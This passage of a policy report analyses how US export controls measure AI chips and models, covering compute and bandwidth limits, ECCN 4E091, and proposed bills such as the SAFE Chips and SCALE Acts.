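| Factor of 50 | 32,500 | 650 | 13 | 1 |

A regulator who chose a limit at the start would not know whether, three years later, the ability would require a large data centre or a single chip.

Small clusters may benefit less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from newer model designs depends on the size of the training run. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two changes whose benefit depends on size in this way account for 88 percent of the total gain in the study. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from companies training ever larger models,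 and someone with 33 chips would not get all of it. But the evidence is thin, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions extrapolate to 10²³.

### Distillation, longer reasoning and weaker chips

Developers can also copy an ability through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training computation. Because somebody has to train the large model first, distillation lowers the minimum computation needed by followers but not by the first developer. A hardware limit can therefore delay a country's access to a new ability only while its developers have no stronger model to copy.

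Longer reasoning also changes the minimum, because it lets a model gain ability from computation at run time instead of in training. Companies have released models that work through a problem at length before answering since September 2024. On some benchmarks, this was as large an improvement as the Transformer, according to a study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same list includes an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's general index of model ability, the best models have gained 14 points per year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

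Caputo argues that laws based on training computation could miss new sources of ability. This objection is sound. His essay also suggests that larger training runs may no longer bring worthwhile gains, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-5.

Longer reasoning also makes "useful speed" harder to define. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering takes 17 minutes at 20 tokens per second and under 2 minutes at 200. The slower chip would be nearly useless for a live conversation but adequate for searching a program for security flaws overnight. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes a very large amount of reasoning, only a big cluster may be able to produce it. In that case, the total amount of hardware would matter more than the speed of each chip.

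Finally, an ability may require a minimum amount of computation but no particular chip. Going by peak arithmetic speed, about 217,000 H20s could replace the 32,500 H100s in the example, but that would not bring any single H20 closer to the threshold.

Researchers are developing ways to train one model across several distant clusters that exchange data only occasionally. Barnett warns that a developer could use these methods to stay below a limit on the size of any one cluster. One response he mentions is to limit the total memory of clusters that governments do not monitor, which would also be a threshold on hardware.

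### A score that once took 540 billion parameters

MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 percent. In 2022, Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of its time, reached 69 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scores about 85 percent, though Epoch AI says the model was trained with the same amount of computation as GPT-3.

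The table converts these models into hardware, using the same assumptions about training speed and 8 bits per weight for running.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) | gpt-oss-20b (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 44% | 69% | 85% |
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 540 | 21 |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| H100s to train it in 90 days | 100 | 810 | 100 |
| Memory for the weights (GB) | 175 | 540 | 21 |
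| H100s to hold the weights | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Training gpt-oss-20b took about an eighth as much computation as training PaLM. Matching PaLM's score must take even less, because gpt-oss-20b scored 16 points higher. The hardware needed to run the model has changed even more. The RTX 4090D, the gaming card that Nvidia redesigned to qualify for the exemption from 3A090, can hold gpt-oss-20b at 8 bits in its 24 gigabytes of memory. Because the model uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token, the card's memory bandwidth allows up to 280 tokens per second for a single user, compared with at most 43 for PaLM on seven H100s.

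A running threshold based on PaLM's score would therefore have covered only multi-chip servers in 2022 but also an exempt gaming card by 2025. It might now cover phones. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from 2026 that runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model two years earlier. He calculates that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by a factor of 450 in 23 months. That figure must rely on a guess about GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published.

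Benchmark scores probably exaggerate how quickly small models catch up. The MMLU questions have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

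Models with the newest abilities still need many high-end chips to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs at least 18 H100s just to hold its weights at 4 bits. A running threshold set at the abilities of the best current models would cover only large servers at first, but within a year or two it could cover ordinary consumer products unless the regulator kept raising it.

### Stating the minimum when a chip is classified

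The premise that a regulator can state the minimum in advance is the weakest of the three. An exporter classifies a chip once, but buyers may use it for five years or more. The regulator would have to predict what developers will be able to do with the chip over that time.

Barnett writes that nobody currently knows how to predict a model's abilities before training, or how to measure whether a model could, on its own, speed up AI research dangerously. Nobody can put a figure on the minimum computing resources an ability requires until somebody has trained a model that has it, and even that figure is only an upper limit, because a more efficient method may exist.

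A training threshold also can't be applied directly to a single chip. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the regulator would have to assume a cluster size and a deadline. With 100,000 chips and 90 days, the H100 would exceed the threshold and the H20 would not. With 300,000 chips and the same deadline, both would exceed it. The cluster size and deadline don't appear on a chip's datasheet, and both depend on what the buyer can afford.

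An examiner could not check the result by experiment either, since that would mean renting a data centre for three months. In practice, the examiner would have to multiply the chip's peak operations per second by the assumed number of chips, time and efficiency. But these multipliers would be the same for every chip, so the ranking would be exactly the same as ranking by peak operations per second. A threshold on TPP would give nearly the same result with less work.

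An examiner could test a running threshold directly by loading a model with the specified ability and timing it. This amounts to measuring delivered throughput on a reference workload, and it has the same problems with software and deliberately low scores. The regulator would also have to replace the reference model whenever a smaller one reached the same ability. A chip classified as below the threshold in January could then be above it in June without any change to the chip or its software.

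### ECCN 4E091

BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The entry covered the parameters of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including later fine-tuning but not data collection and preparation. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories if they met security conditions. The entry also covered some models trained abroad, if the developers had used chips subject to American rules.

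The Bureau of Industry and Security called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Its technical experts also expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

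The entry did not cover open-weight models, whose developers had published the weights. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies could also fine-tune a published model without making it subject to the controls if the extra training used no more than the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of a reference figure.

BIS built capability into the rule through that reference figure, which was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model trained with fewer operations than this was exempt, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal it when a better one was free to download. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence,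 and the fine-tuning allowance would rise to 7.5 × 10²⁵.

BIS explained the adjustment as an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the legal text compared numbers of operations. Suppose one developer published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a less efficient developer used 1.5 × 10²⁶ to train a worse model that it kept private. Matching the open model would take at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the private model would not qualify for the exemption, and its owner would need a licence to export it even though a better model was freely available. The text also didn't specify whose training methods to assume when working out how many operations a model "needed".

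The result would also have depended on which benchmarks were used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. A closed model that led the field six months earlier would be no better than the best open one if the gap were four months, but would still be ahead if it were eight. "Widely used" benchmarks are mostly public, so the rule would probably have exempted more models than private tests would justify.

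BIS never had to resolve these problems. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, and that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts were still valid. BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. BIS says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how well the control on weights would have worked.

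### Compute as a first filter and tests of ability

A threshold on training computation has practical advantages despite its faults. Developers of large models set a computation budget before training, so they know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. People who agree on what counts as training will calculate the same number. The threshold also spares small companies. Caputo writes that governments could concentrate on a few large developers because training a leading model took enormous quantities of scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track.

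Another option is to test the finished model. If the concern is that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testers can measure how much it helps with related tasks. This avoids the problem of algorithmic progress, because a model that gives dangerous help fails the test whether its developer used 10²⁶ or 10²⁴ training operations.

But a test can understate what a model can do, just as a speed test can understate a chip's performance. The testers may write poor prompts, allow too little time for reasoning, or leave out tools that a real user would have. Other people may also fine-tune the model after its release and bring out abilities that the test missed. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that scores are difficult to translate into levels of risk.

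A model's ability also varies by task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. The two models could rank differently under a control aimed at cyberattacks than under one based on general ability.

The European Union's AI Act combines a capability threshold with an operation count. Under Article 51, the provider of a general-purpose model has extra obligations if evaluations show that the model has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. Caputo expects this presumption to matter more in practice than its wording suggests, because regulators can't test every model and need some way to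 choose which ones to test.

Using computation to decide which models to test is sensible, because if a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost only the cost of the test. The danger is that models below the threshold, such as distilled ones, may never be tested. Combining a computation threshold with capability tests also doesn't help classify chips, which have no capabilities of their own to test.

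### Using capability to choose other limits

Model capability therefore can't define a controlled chip. A threshold based on which models a chip can train reduces to an operation count, one based on which models it can run becomes a speed test whose reference model keeps changing, and a control on the models themselves doesn't cover hardware. Capability can still help officials decide where to set limits expressed in other units.

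In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted most countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", so it gave each an allocation measured in TPP. Caputo puts the allocation at 50,000 advanced chips. Under the earlier assumptions, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is above the same rule's threshold for model weights. The two limits were therefore inconsistent, because a country that pooled its whole allocation could have trained a model that BIS considered too dangerous to export.

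Officials could check the current limit on remote access in the same way. Its 12,000,000 aggregate TPP equals about 760 H100s, which could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, nearly as many as Google used to train PaLM. Modern methods would produce a far better model than PaLM from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a year from now those 760 chips could train a model that would take 7,600 chips today.

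An official who knows this can decide whether 12,000,000 is still the right number, and can check the answer against the best models developers have trained with about that much computation. The estimate may be several times too high or too low, but exporters don't need to repeat it. They only have to add up the TPP of the chips.

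## Combining metrics and setting their levels

ECCN 3A090 already combines two metrics, TPP and performance density. A regulator who wants to add others, such as memory bandwidth, has to decide how to combine the limits and how high to set each one.

### Why no single number predicts decode speed

The roofline bound estimates decode speed from arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, add memory capacity and the time chips need to exchange results. Their model, called LIMINAL, comes from Nvidia's research division. Its main formula is

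time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (memory time) + synchronisation time.

The roofline bound gives the first two times from the chips' combined arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Synchronisation takes time because chips that share a model have to combine partial results several times in each layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation). Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among more than 16.

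The formula leaves out memory capacity, but the weights and caches still have to fit in memory. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs a 15.75-gigabyte cache for one 64,000-token conversation. Serving 32 such conversations at once takes at least 881 gigabytes, including the weights.

Davies and colleagues apply the model to several hypothetical chips. The table shows the formula's results for eight of each chip running an 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter language model at 8-bit precision for a single user with a short conversation.

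| Memory type | TPP | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Tokens per second, 0.2 μs per exchange | Tokens per second, 1.5 μs per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 18,000 | 4 | 96 | 447 | 392 |
| HBM4 | 18,000 | 18 | 192 | 1,870 | 1,180 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 18,000 | 30 | 36 | 2,940 | 1,530 |
| SRAM | 9,000 | 117 | 0.5 | Model does not fit | Model does not fit |

TPP cannot distinguish the first three chips, although one is up to 6.6 times as fast as another. Bandwidth ranks those three correctly, but it puts the SRAM chip first, even though eight SRAM chips could not hold the model. Bandwidth also exaggerates the advantage of stacked DRAM. When exchanges are slow, the stacked-DRAM chip is only 3.9 times as fast as the HBM3e chip, despite having 7.5 times the bandwidth.

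Synchronisation matters more as the number of chips grows. With 128 HBM3e chips and Llama 3 405B, reading the weights takes about 0.79 milliseconds per token and synchronising the chips takes 0.57. Doubling the chips' TPP would not reduce either time.

These speeds are upper limits because LIMINAL assumes that data always arrives from memory on time and that software adds no delay. The model is more useful for showing which specifications matter than for predicting a product's score.

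### Any limit or every limit

Suppose a rule limits TPP to 4,800 and memory bandwidth to 4,100 gigabytes per second, and a manufacturer has a chip with a TPP of 10,000 and a bandwidth of 5,000.

If the rule covers only chips that exceed both limits, the manufacturer can cut memory bandwidth to 4,000 and sell the chip without reducing its TPP. Buyers who want it for training lose very little. Alternatively, the manufacturer can cut TPP to 4,700 and double the bandwidth to 10,000. This version would decode small batches twice as fast as the original, which the rule covers. Such a rule lets the manufacturer give up whichever feature its customers value least, as Nvidia did in 2022 when it lowered the A100's interconnect speed.

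If the rule covers chips that exceed either limit, the manufacturer has to cut arithmetic by 53 percent and bandwidth by 20 percent. It can still add features that the rule doesn't limit, such as memory capacity or SRAM, but it has fewer ways to make up the loss.

However, such a rule can cover products that have little to do with AI. A limit of 1,100 gigabytes per second on interconnect bandwidth, for instance, could arguably cover the switch chips that direct traffic in data-centre networks. A switch can carry 51.2 terabits per second (6,400 gigabytes per second) but do almost none of the arithmetic that an AI model needs.

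A regulator could exclude switches by applying the bandwidth limits only to chips above a minimum TPP, but that minimum would have to be very low. Decode for a single user at 8 bits needs two operations per byte, so a chip with 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth needs a TPP of only 64 to use all of it. If the minimum were 500, a manufacturer could sell a chip with a TPP of 499 and any amount of memory bandwidth. With 4,000 gigabytes per second, that chip could serve seven users with short conversations at full speed.

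### Searching for the best permitted chip

A regulator can estimate how much a set of limits would restrict AI by looking for the best chip the limits allow. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) does this for the American limits on TPP, performance density and device bandwidth. It uses design-space exploration, in which a program simulates many possible chips on the same task and compares the results.

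The optimised designs that complied with the rules were 4 percent better at prefill and 27 percent better at decode than a restricted baseline device. This difference is to be expected from rules that limit arithmetic but leave designers free to improve memory. The small gain in prefill suggests that the existing limits restrict that phase fairly well.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different metrics predict performance. The distribution of decode speeds is narrower among chips that share both a TPP and a memory bandwidth than among chips that share only a TPP. Combined metrics gave distributions up to 42.4 times narrower than theoretical compute performance alone. For example, if chips with equal TPP took between 10 and 94.8 milliseconds per token, a distribution 42.4 times narrower would span 2 milliseconds.

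A threshold is more accurate when chips with equal scores have similar speeds. If their speeds differ greatly, any threshold that covers all the fast chips will also cover many slow ones.

However, 42.4 is the best case, and it depends on which designs the simulation includes. Adding chips with extremely fast or slow memory would widen the distribution for TPP alone and make the combined metrics look better by comparison. Manufacturers would never build many of the simulated designs, and the study covers inference but not training. The study is good evidence that combining metrics improves prediction, but it doesn't show that a real rule would be 42 times as accurate.

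Simulations can also assume better software than early physical tests use. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompass, a simulator from the same Princeton group that automatically searches for the best way to arrange each calculation on a simulated chip. Real chips often go on sale with much worse software, as the MI355X did. A simulation may therefore be closer than an early test to what the chip will eventually achieve, which would make it more useful to a regulator.

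Manufacturers can run the same kind of search to find the best chip just below a set of limits, and AI is making this easier. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated systems using general-purpose language models found designs two to three times better than human ones. It envisions a system that could assess thousands of designs per week. Regulators would benefit from running such a search before publishing new limits, since manufacturers will probably run one afterwards.

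### Separate chips for prefill and decode

An operator can run a model on more than one kind of chip. In disaggregated inference, one group of chips runs prefill and sends the key-value caches over a network to another group, which runs decode. Many operators already do this with identical GPUs in both groups. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different chip for each phase and uses LLMCompass to compare both designs with a simulated H100.

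The first tests measured how much of the H100 prefill and decode each need, using BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40 percent made prefill take only 17 percent longer. Halving the arithmetic capacity made decode take 22 percent longer, and removing nearly a fifth of the cores made it take about 2 percent longer.

The proposed prefill chip has larger arithmetic units than the H100 and uses GDDR, which is cheaper than HBM. In simulations it was 8 percent faster than the H100 at prefill and cost 52 percent less. The decode chip has fast memory but smaller arithmetic units and caches. It achieved 97 percent of the H100's decode performance with a 28 percent lower power rating. Clusters that combined the two chips cost 19 to 41 percent less than the simulated alternatives with the same performance.

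Nobody has built these chips, but real products are becoming specialised. Nvidia pairs its SRAM-based Groq 3 with GPUs for decode. Huawei has two versions of its Ascend 950 processor, the PR intended for prefill and recommendation and the DT for decode and training. Decode chips could differ from GPUs more than the SPAD design does. *RPU* (2026), another chip proposal, notes that systems based on chips like the H100 allocate only 30 to 40 percent of their rated power to memory interfaces, so decode leaves much of the rest unused.

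Specialised chips are a serious problem for a rule that covers only chips above every limit. A prefill chip could have a very high TPP and slow memory, while a decode chip could have fast memory and a low TPP. The rule would cover neither, although together they could serve a model better than a chip that exceeds both limits.

A rule that covers any chip exceeding at least one limit would do better, but it would still rate each chip separately. Davies and colleagues note that DeepSeek used ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill. If a company used the same ratio and could buy H20s for decode, it would need high-TPP chips in only one of every 11 machines.

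A Chinese company could use Huawei's chips in that machine. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* puts the Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H20 at 148 trillion. The 910C's TPP is therefore about 12,500, more than five times the H20's, but the H20 has 25 percent more memory bandwidth. Measuring the H20 alone would not show that it is worth more to a buyer who can pair it with a 910C.

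A limit on interconnect bandwidth would not prevent the pairing either. The SPAD design assumes a network between machines that carries 50 gigabytes per second per chip. At that speed, one chip could send the 1.3-gigabyte cache of a 4,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B in 26 milliseconds.

### The six limits in the SAFE Chips Act

U.S. Congress' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), which six senators proposed in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to refuse every application to export an "advanced integrated circuit" to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A chip would meet the definition if it reached any one of six limits.

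| Measure | Limit | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 | 2,370 |
| TPP and performance density | 2,400 and 1.6 | 2,370 and 2.9 |
| TPP and performance density | 1,600 and 3.2 | 2,370 and 2.9 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,100 | 900 |
| DRAM and interconnect bandwidth combined (GB/s) | 5,000 | 4,900 |

Several of these limits were deliberately set just above the H20's specifications. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2025), the bill's lead sponsor, the definition covers any chips more powerful than those then licensed for export to these countries. The bill also covers products already listed under 3A090 or 4A090 and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to them. That phrase could cover a chip designed to avoid the limits, but an exporter could not tell from a datasheet whether it applied.

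The first three limits repeat those in 3A090, and the three bandwidth limits are new. The new limits would cover an H20 with its memory bandwidth doubled to 8,000 gigabytes per second, which 3A090 would not cover. They would also cover the hypothetical Groq 3 with a TPP just below 2,400 and a large die, because the Groq 3 has 2,500 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth.

A manufacturer could get that last chip below the limit by reducing its interconnect bandwidth to 1,000 gigabytes per second, and a single user would hardly notice. For one user of Llama 3 405B, each exchange between chips involves only about 33 kilobytes of results, which take about 0.03 microseconds to send at that speed. This is a small fraction of the 0.2 to 1.5 microseconds LIMINAL allows for an exchange. The delay before the data arrives matters far more, and the bill does not limit it. The chip's SRAM would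 not count towards DRAM bandwidth, so the chip would be below all six limits.

The bill's limits apply only to circuits with "digital processing units", the same wording that leaves the status of analog grids unclear under 3A090. The bill also excludes products "not designed or marketed for data centers". 3A090 has a similar exemption that ends at a TPP of 4,800, but the bill's exemption has no upper limit. A powerful gaming card such as the RTX 5090 would still need a licence under the existing rules, but the bill would not require the government to refuse one.

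Ning and Wentzlaff suggest replacing this marketing test with architectural limits that would define gaming chips whose design limits their AI performance. This would be a better test in principle, because a card works the same way however its manufacturer advertises it, but it would be harder to apply to current gaming cards, which use AI arithmetic to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

### How fixed limits age

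The choice of level can matter as much as the choice of metric. The GAIN AI Act sets its memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second and the SAFE Chips Act sets its limit at 4,100, so the H20 exceeds the first limit but not the second. Transformer lists the H20 among the chips that the GAIN AI Act would cover.

The SAFE Chips Act would fix its limits for 30 months. After that, the Commerce Department could change them if a majority of an interagency committee agreed. Congress may soon pass a different fixed rule. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) for at least 18 months.

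Fixed limits on different metrics become outdated at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. If these rates continue, a fixed limit on arithmetic speed will become outdated sooner than one on memory size or bandwidth.

| Time after the limits are set | Increase in arithmetic speed | Increase in memory bandwidth |
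|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 30 months | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 11 times | 2.8 times |

Suppose a modest product starts at one eighth of both limits. At these rates, its successors would reach the arithmetic limit in 4.3 years and the bandwidth limit in about ten. Even without amendment, then, whether a chip is covered would come to depend in most cases on the arithmetic limit if the rule covers chips above either limit, and on the bandwidth limit if it covers only chips above both.

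To keep both limits at the same distance from Nvidia's best chips, a regulator would have to raise the arithmetic limit by about 62 percent per year and the bandwidth limit by about 23 percent. A regulator who wanted the gap to grow could leave the limits unchanged, but more ordinary products would then need licences. These rates are for data-centre chips, and gaming cards may improve at a different pace.

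The metric also affects how large a policy change looks. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, recent changes to the export rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That 6.7-fold reduction matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, so the change would be far smaller for a company that mainly needed fast decode for a few users.

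### Tying the limit to China's own chips

A regulator could also base the limit on what China can already make. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed this in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to the Commerce Secretary. Under his "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell chips only marginally better than the best that China produces on a commercially relevant scale. The government would assess those chips every year by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

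The letter also proposed keeping China's total computing power below 10 percent of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Any per-chip limit, whatever metric it uses, allows buyers to accumulate computing power by purchasing many chips that fall below it.

Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the SCALE Act, in April 2026. Its main rule would allow exports of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of those that adversaries make in large enough numbers to meet at least 25 percent of their annual demand (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). The bill would also lower the cap on total hardware to 5 percent of America's, beyond which applicants should expect refusal.

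The 110 percent rule is simple to apply with one metric but not with several, because the Chinese chip with the highest TPP may not have the fastest memory. For example, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a planned TPP of about 8,000 and memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, while the 910C has a higher TPP but a bandwidth of only 3.2 terabytes per second. The table shows the limits each chip would set if it met the production test.

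| Reference chip | TPP limit | Memory bandwidth limit (GB/s) | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 13,700 | 3,520 | Exceeds TPP limit | Exceeds bandwidth limit |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 4,400 | Exceeds TPP limit | Below both |

The bill refers to "the most capable" item without explaining how to rank chips that lead on different metrics. It leaves the details to the Commerce Department, which could set the limit at the highest figure for each metric, but then no single chip that China makes would match the limit on every metric.

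The wording on memory is also unclear. The bill lists "memory capacity bandwidth", while the committee's summary mentions only memory capacity. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a capacity limit of 110 percent would be about 141 gigabytes. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, so it would fall below that limit, but it would exceed one based on the 910C's bandwidth.

The production test depends on figures that are hard to obtain. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If Chinese buyers wanted 2 million AI chips a year, a chip model would have to reach 500,000 to qualify. On the first estimate, no Ascend model could qualify, and the bill would require the government to refuse all applications. On the second, a single model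 could qualify if it accounted for at least 500,000 of those chips.

Huawei could also influence the result. If it made 600,000 chips of one model, that model would set a limit for American exports. If it divided the same output equally between two models, neither would reach 500,000, and the bill would shut its American competitors out of the market. A regulator could prevent this by counting similar models together, but would then need a definition of "similar".

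Phillips-Robins and Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, support tying export limits to Chinese chips but doubt that intelligence agencies are suited to estimating commercial production. They warn that with annual updates, one mistake would affect a whole year of orders, and the chips would stay in use for years. Overestimates would be particularly hard to correct under the SCALE Act, which allows the limit to fall only if the Commerce Secretary identifies a specific threat to national security.

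The proposal would also keep exports far behind the best American chips. In Senate testimony in June 2026, David Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. At 110 percent of Huawei's performance, the best permitted export would have 14 to 22 percent of the performance of Nvidia's leading chips, or about 6 percent if the gap reached 17 times. The rule would be much stricter than the January 2026 policy on the H200, unless Chinese chips improved faster than Feith expects.

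### A separate metric for each technology

All these proposals apply the same metrics to every chip they cover. A regulator could instead give each computing technology its own metric and threshold, as BIS did for quantum computers in September 2024.

A quantum computer's usefulness depends on how many qubits it has (units of information that can represent combinations of 0 and 1) and how often its operations go wrong. ECCN 4A906 therefore combines the number of working qubits with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation called C-NOT. The entry covers a machine with 34 to 99 qubits if its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and it continues to rise in steps as the number of qubits increases. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits are covered regardless of their error rate.

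These steps let the regulator account for how qubit count and error rate work together, which a single limit on either number would not do. A machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 1 in 500 is below the threshold, but one with 250 qubits and the same error rate is above it.

An entry for analog AI chips could similarly combine the number of cells a chip reads per second with the accuracy of the result. For example, it might cover chips that read 300 trillion cells per second at 8-bit accuracy, or 600 trillion at 4-bit accuracy. Both correspond to a TPP of 4,800. The entry would mainly add a rule for how an examiner should measure accuracy, which TPP lacks for analog hardware.

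But quantum computers are an easier case. They are suited to different problems from AI chips, so BIS didn't have to decide how many qubits are equivalent to one H100. Analog and digital AI chips do the same work, so if one had a looser threshold, manufacturers could switch to it.

Manufacturers could also package a digital chip just below the digital limit with an analog chip just below the analog limit, giving the package nearly twice the permitted performance. A rule could prevent this by expressing each chip's performance as a fraction of its limit and adding the fractions. Two chips at 98 percent of their limits would score 1.96, above a combined limit of 1.

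Separate entries would also leave new technologies uncontrolled until BIS wrote a threshold for them. BIS could control a whole technology in advance, as ECCN 4A004 does for optical and neural computers, but that would also restrict harmless prototypes.

Sometimes BIS can cover a different technology by explaining how to apply an existing threshold, without setting a new one. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that manufacturers of CPUs (a computer's general-purpose processors) often don't report the operation rate that BIS uses to identify AI chips, and recommends that BIS explain how to calculate it for a CPU. BIS could write a similar note for analog grids that specifies which bit length to use. If it also removed the requirement for digital processing units, it could then apply the existing TPP thresholds to analog grids.

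## How a metric is checked when a chip is classified

A chip's designer is usually the first to classify it, often before it is made. The designer calculates TPP and performance density from the planned circuits and compares them with the limits in ECCN 3A090. Other companies then rely on the result: the foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), the packager that mounts the chip and attaches its memory, and the exporter that ships it.

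A designer who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the chip, or request an advisory opinion on how the rules apply to it. BIS normally works from the specifications and brochures that the applicant sends, without testing the chip.

At the border, the exporter declares the ECCN in an electronic filing. Customs officers can compare it with the invoice, the model number and any licence, but they can't determine a chip's TPP by inspecting the shipment. US rules cover many chips that go straight from a foundry in Taiwan to a customer in Singapore, because the foundry uses American tools and software, but American officers never handle those chips.

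### What exists at each stage

| Stage | What exists | What somebody other than the designer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuit plans and simulations | Number of arithmetic units, planned memory connections |
| Order with a foundry | Design file, manufacturing process, die size | Die area, estimated number of transistors |
| Packaging | Finished dies and memory | Number of dies and HBM stacks in each package |
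| First samples | Working chip, early software | Clock speed, bandwidth, first tests of speed and energy use |
| Export | Finished product, firmware, datasheet | All of these, on samples from the shipment |

A foundry has to decide whether to accept an order months before there is a working chip, so it can't use a measured benchmark. The designer can simulate the chip's speed, but the foundry would struggle to repeat the simulation, and a designer who wants a low score can choose the software that the simulation runs.

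In its January 2025 rule on foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that a foundry may be unable to judge a chip's performance from the design file, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the file and the analysis can be difficult in any case. The customer could also send the finished dies to another company, which might combine several of them into a much more powerful product. BIS concluded that its controls would work better if they relied on facts that the foundry can verify. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work out the number of transistors in the final package by talking to the packager.

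### Theoretical maximums and published claims

The technical notes to 3A090 rely on the manufacturer's highest published claim. They also require the rate of multiply-accumulates to be "calculated at its maximum value theoretically possible" (quoted by CSET).

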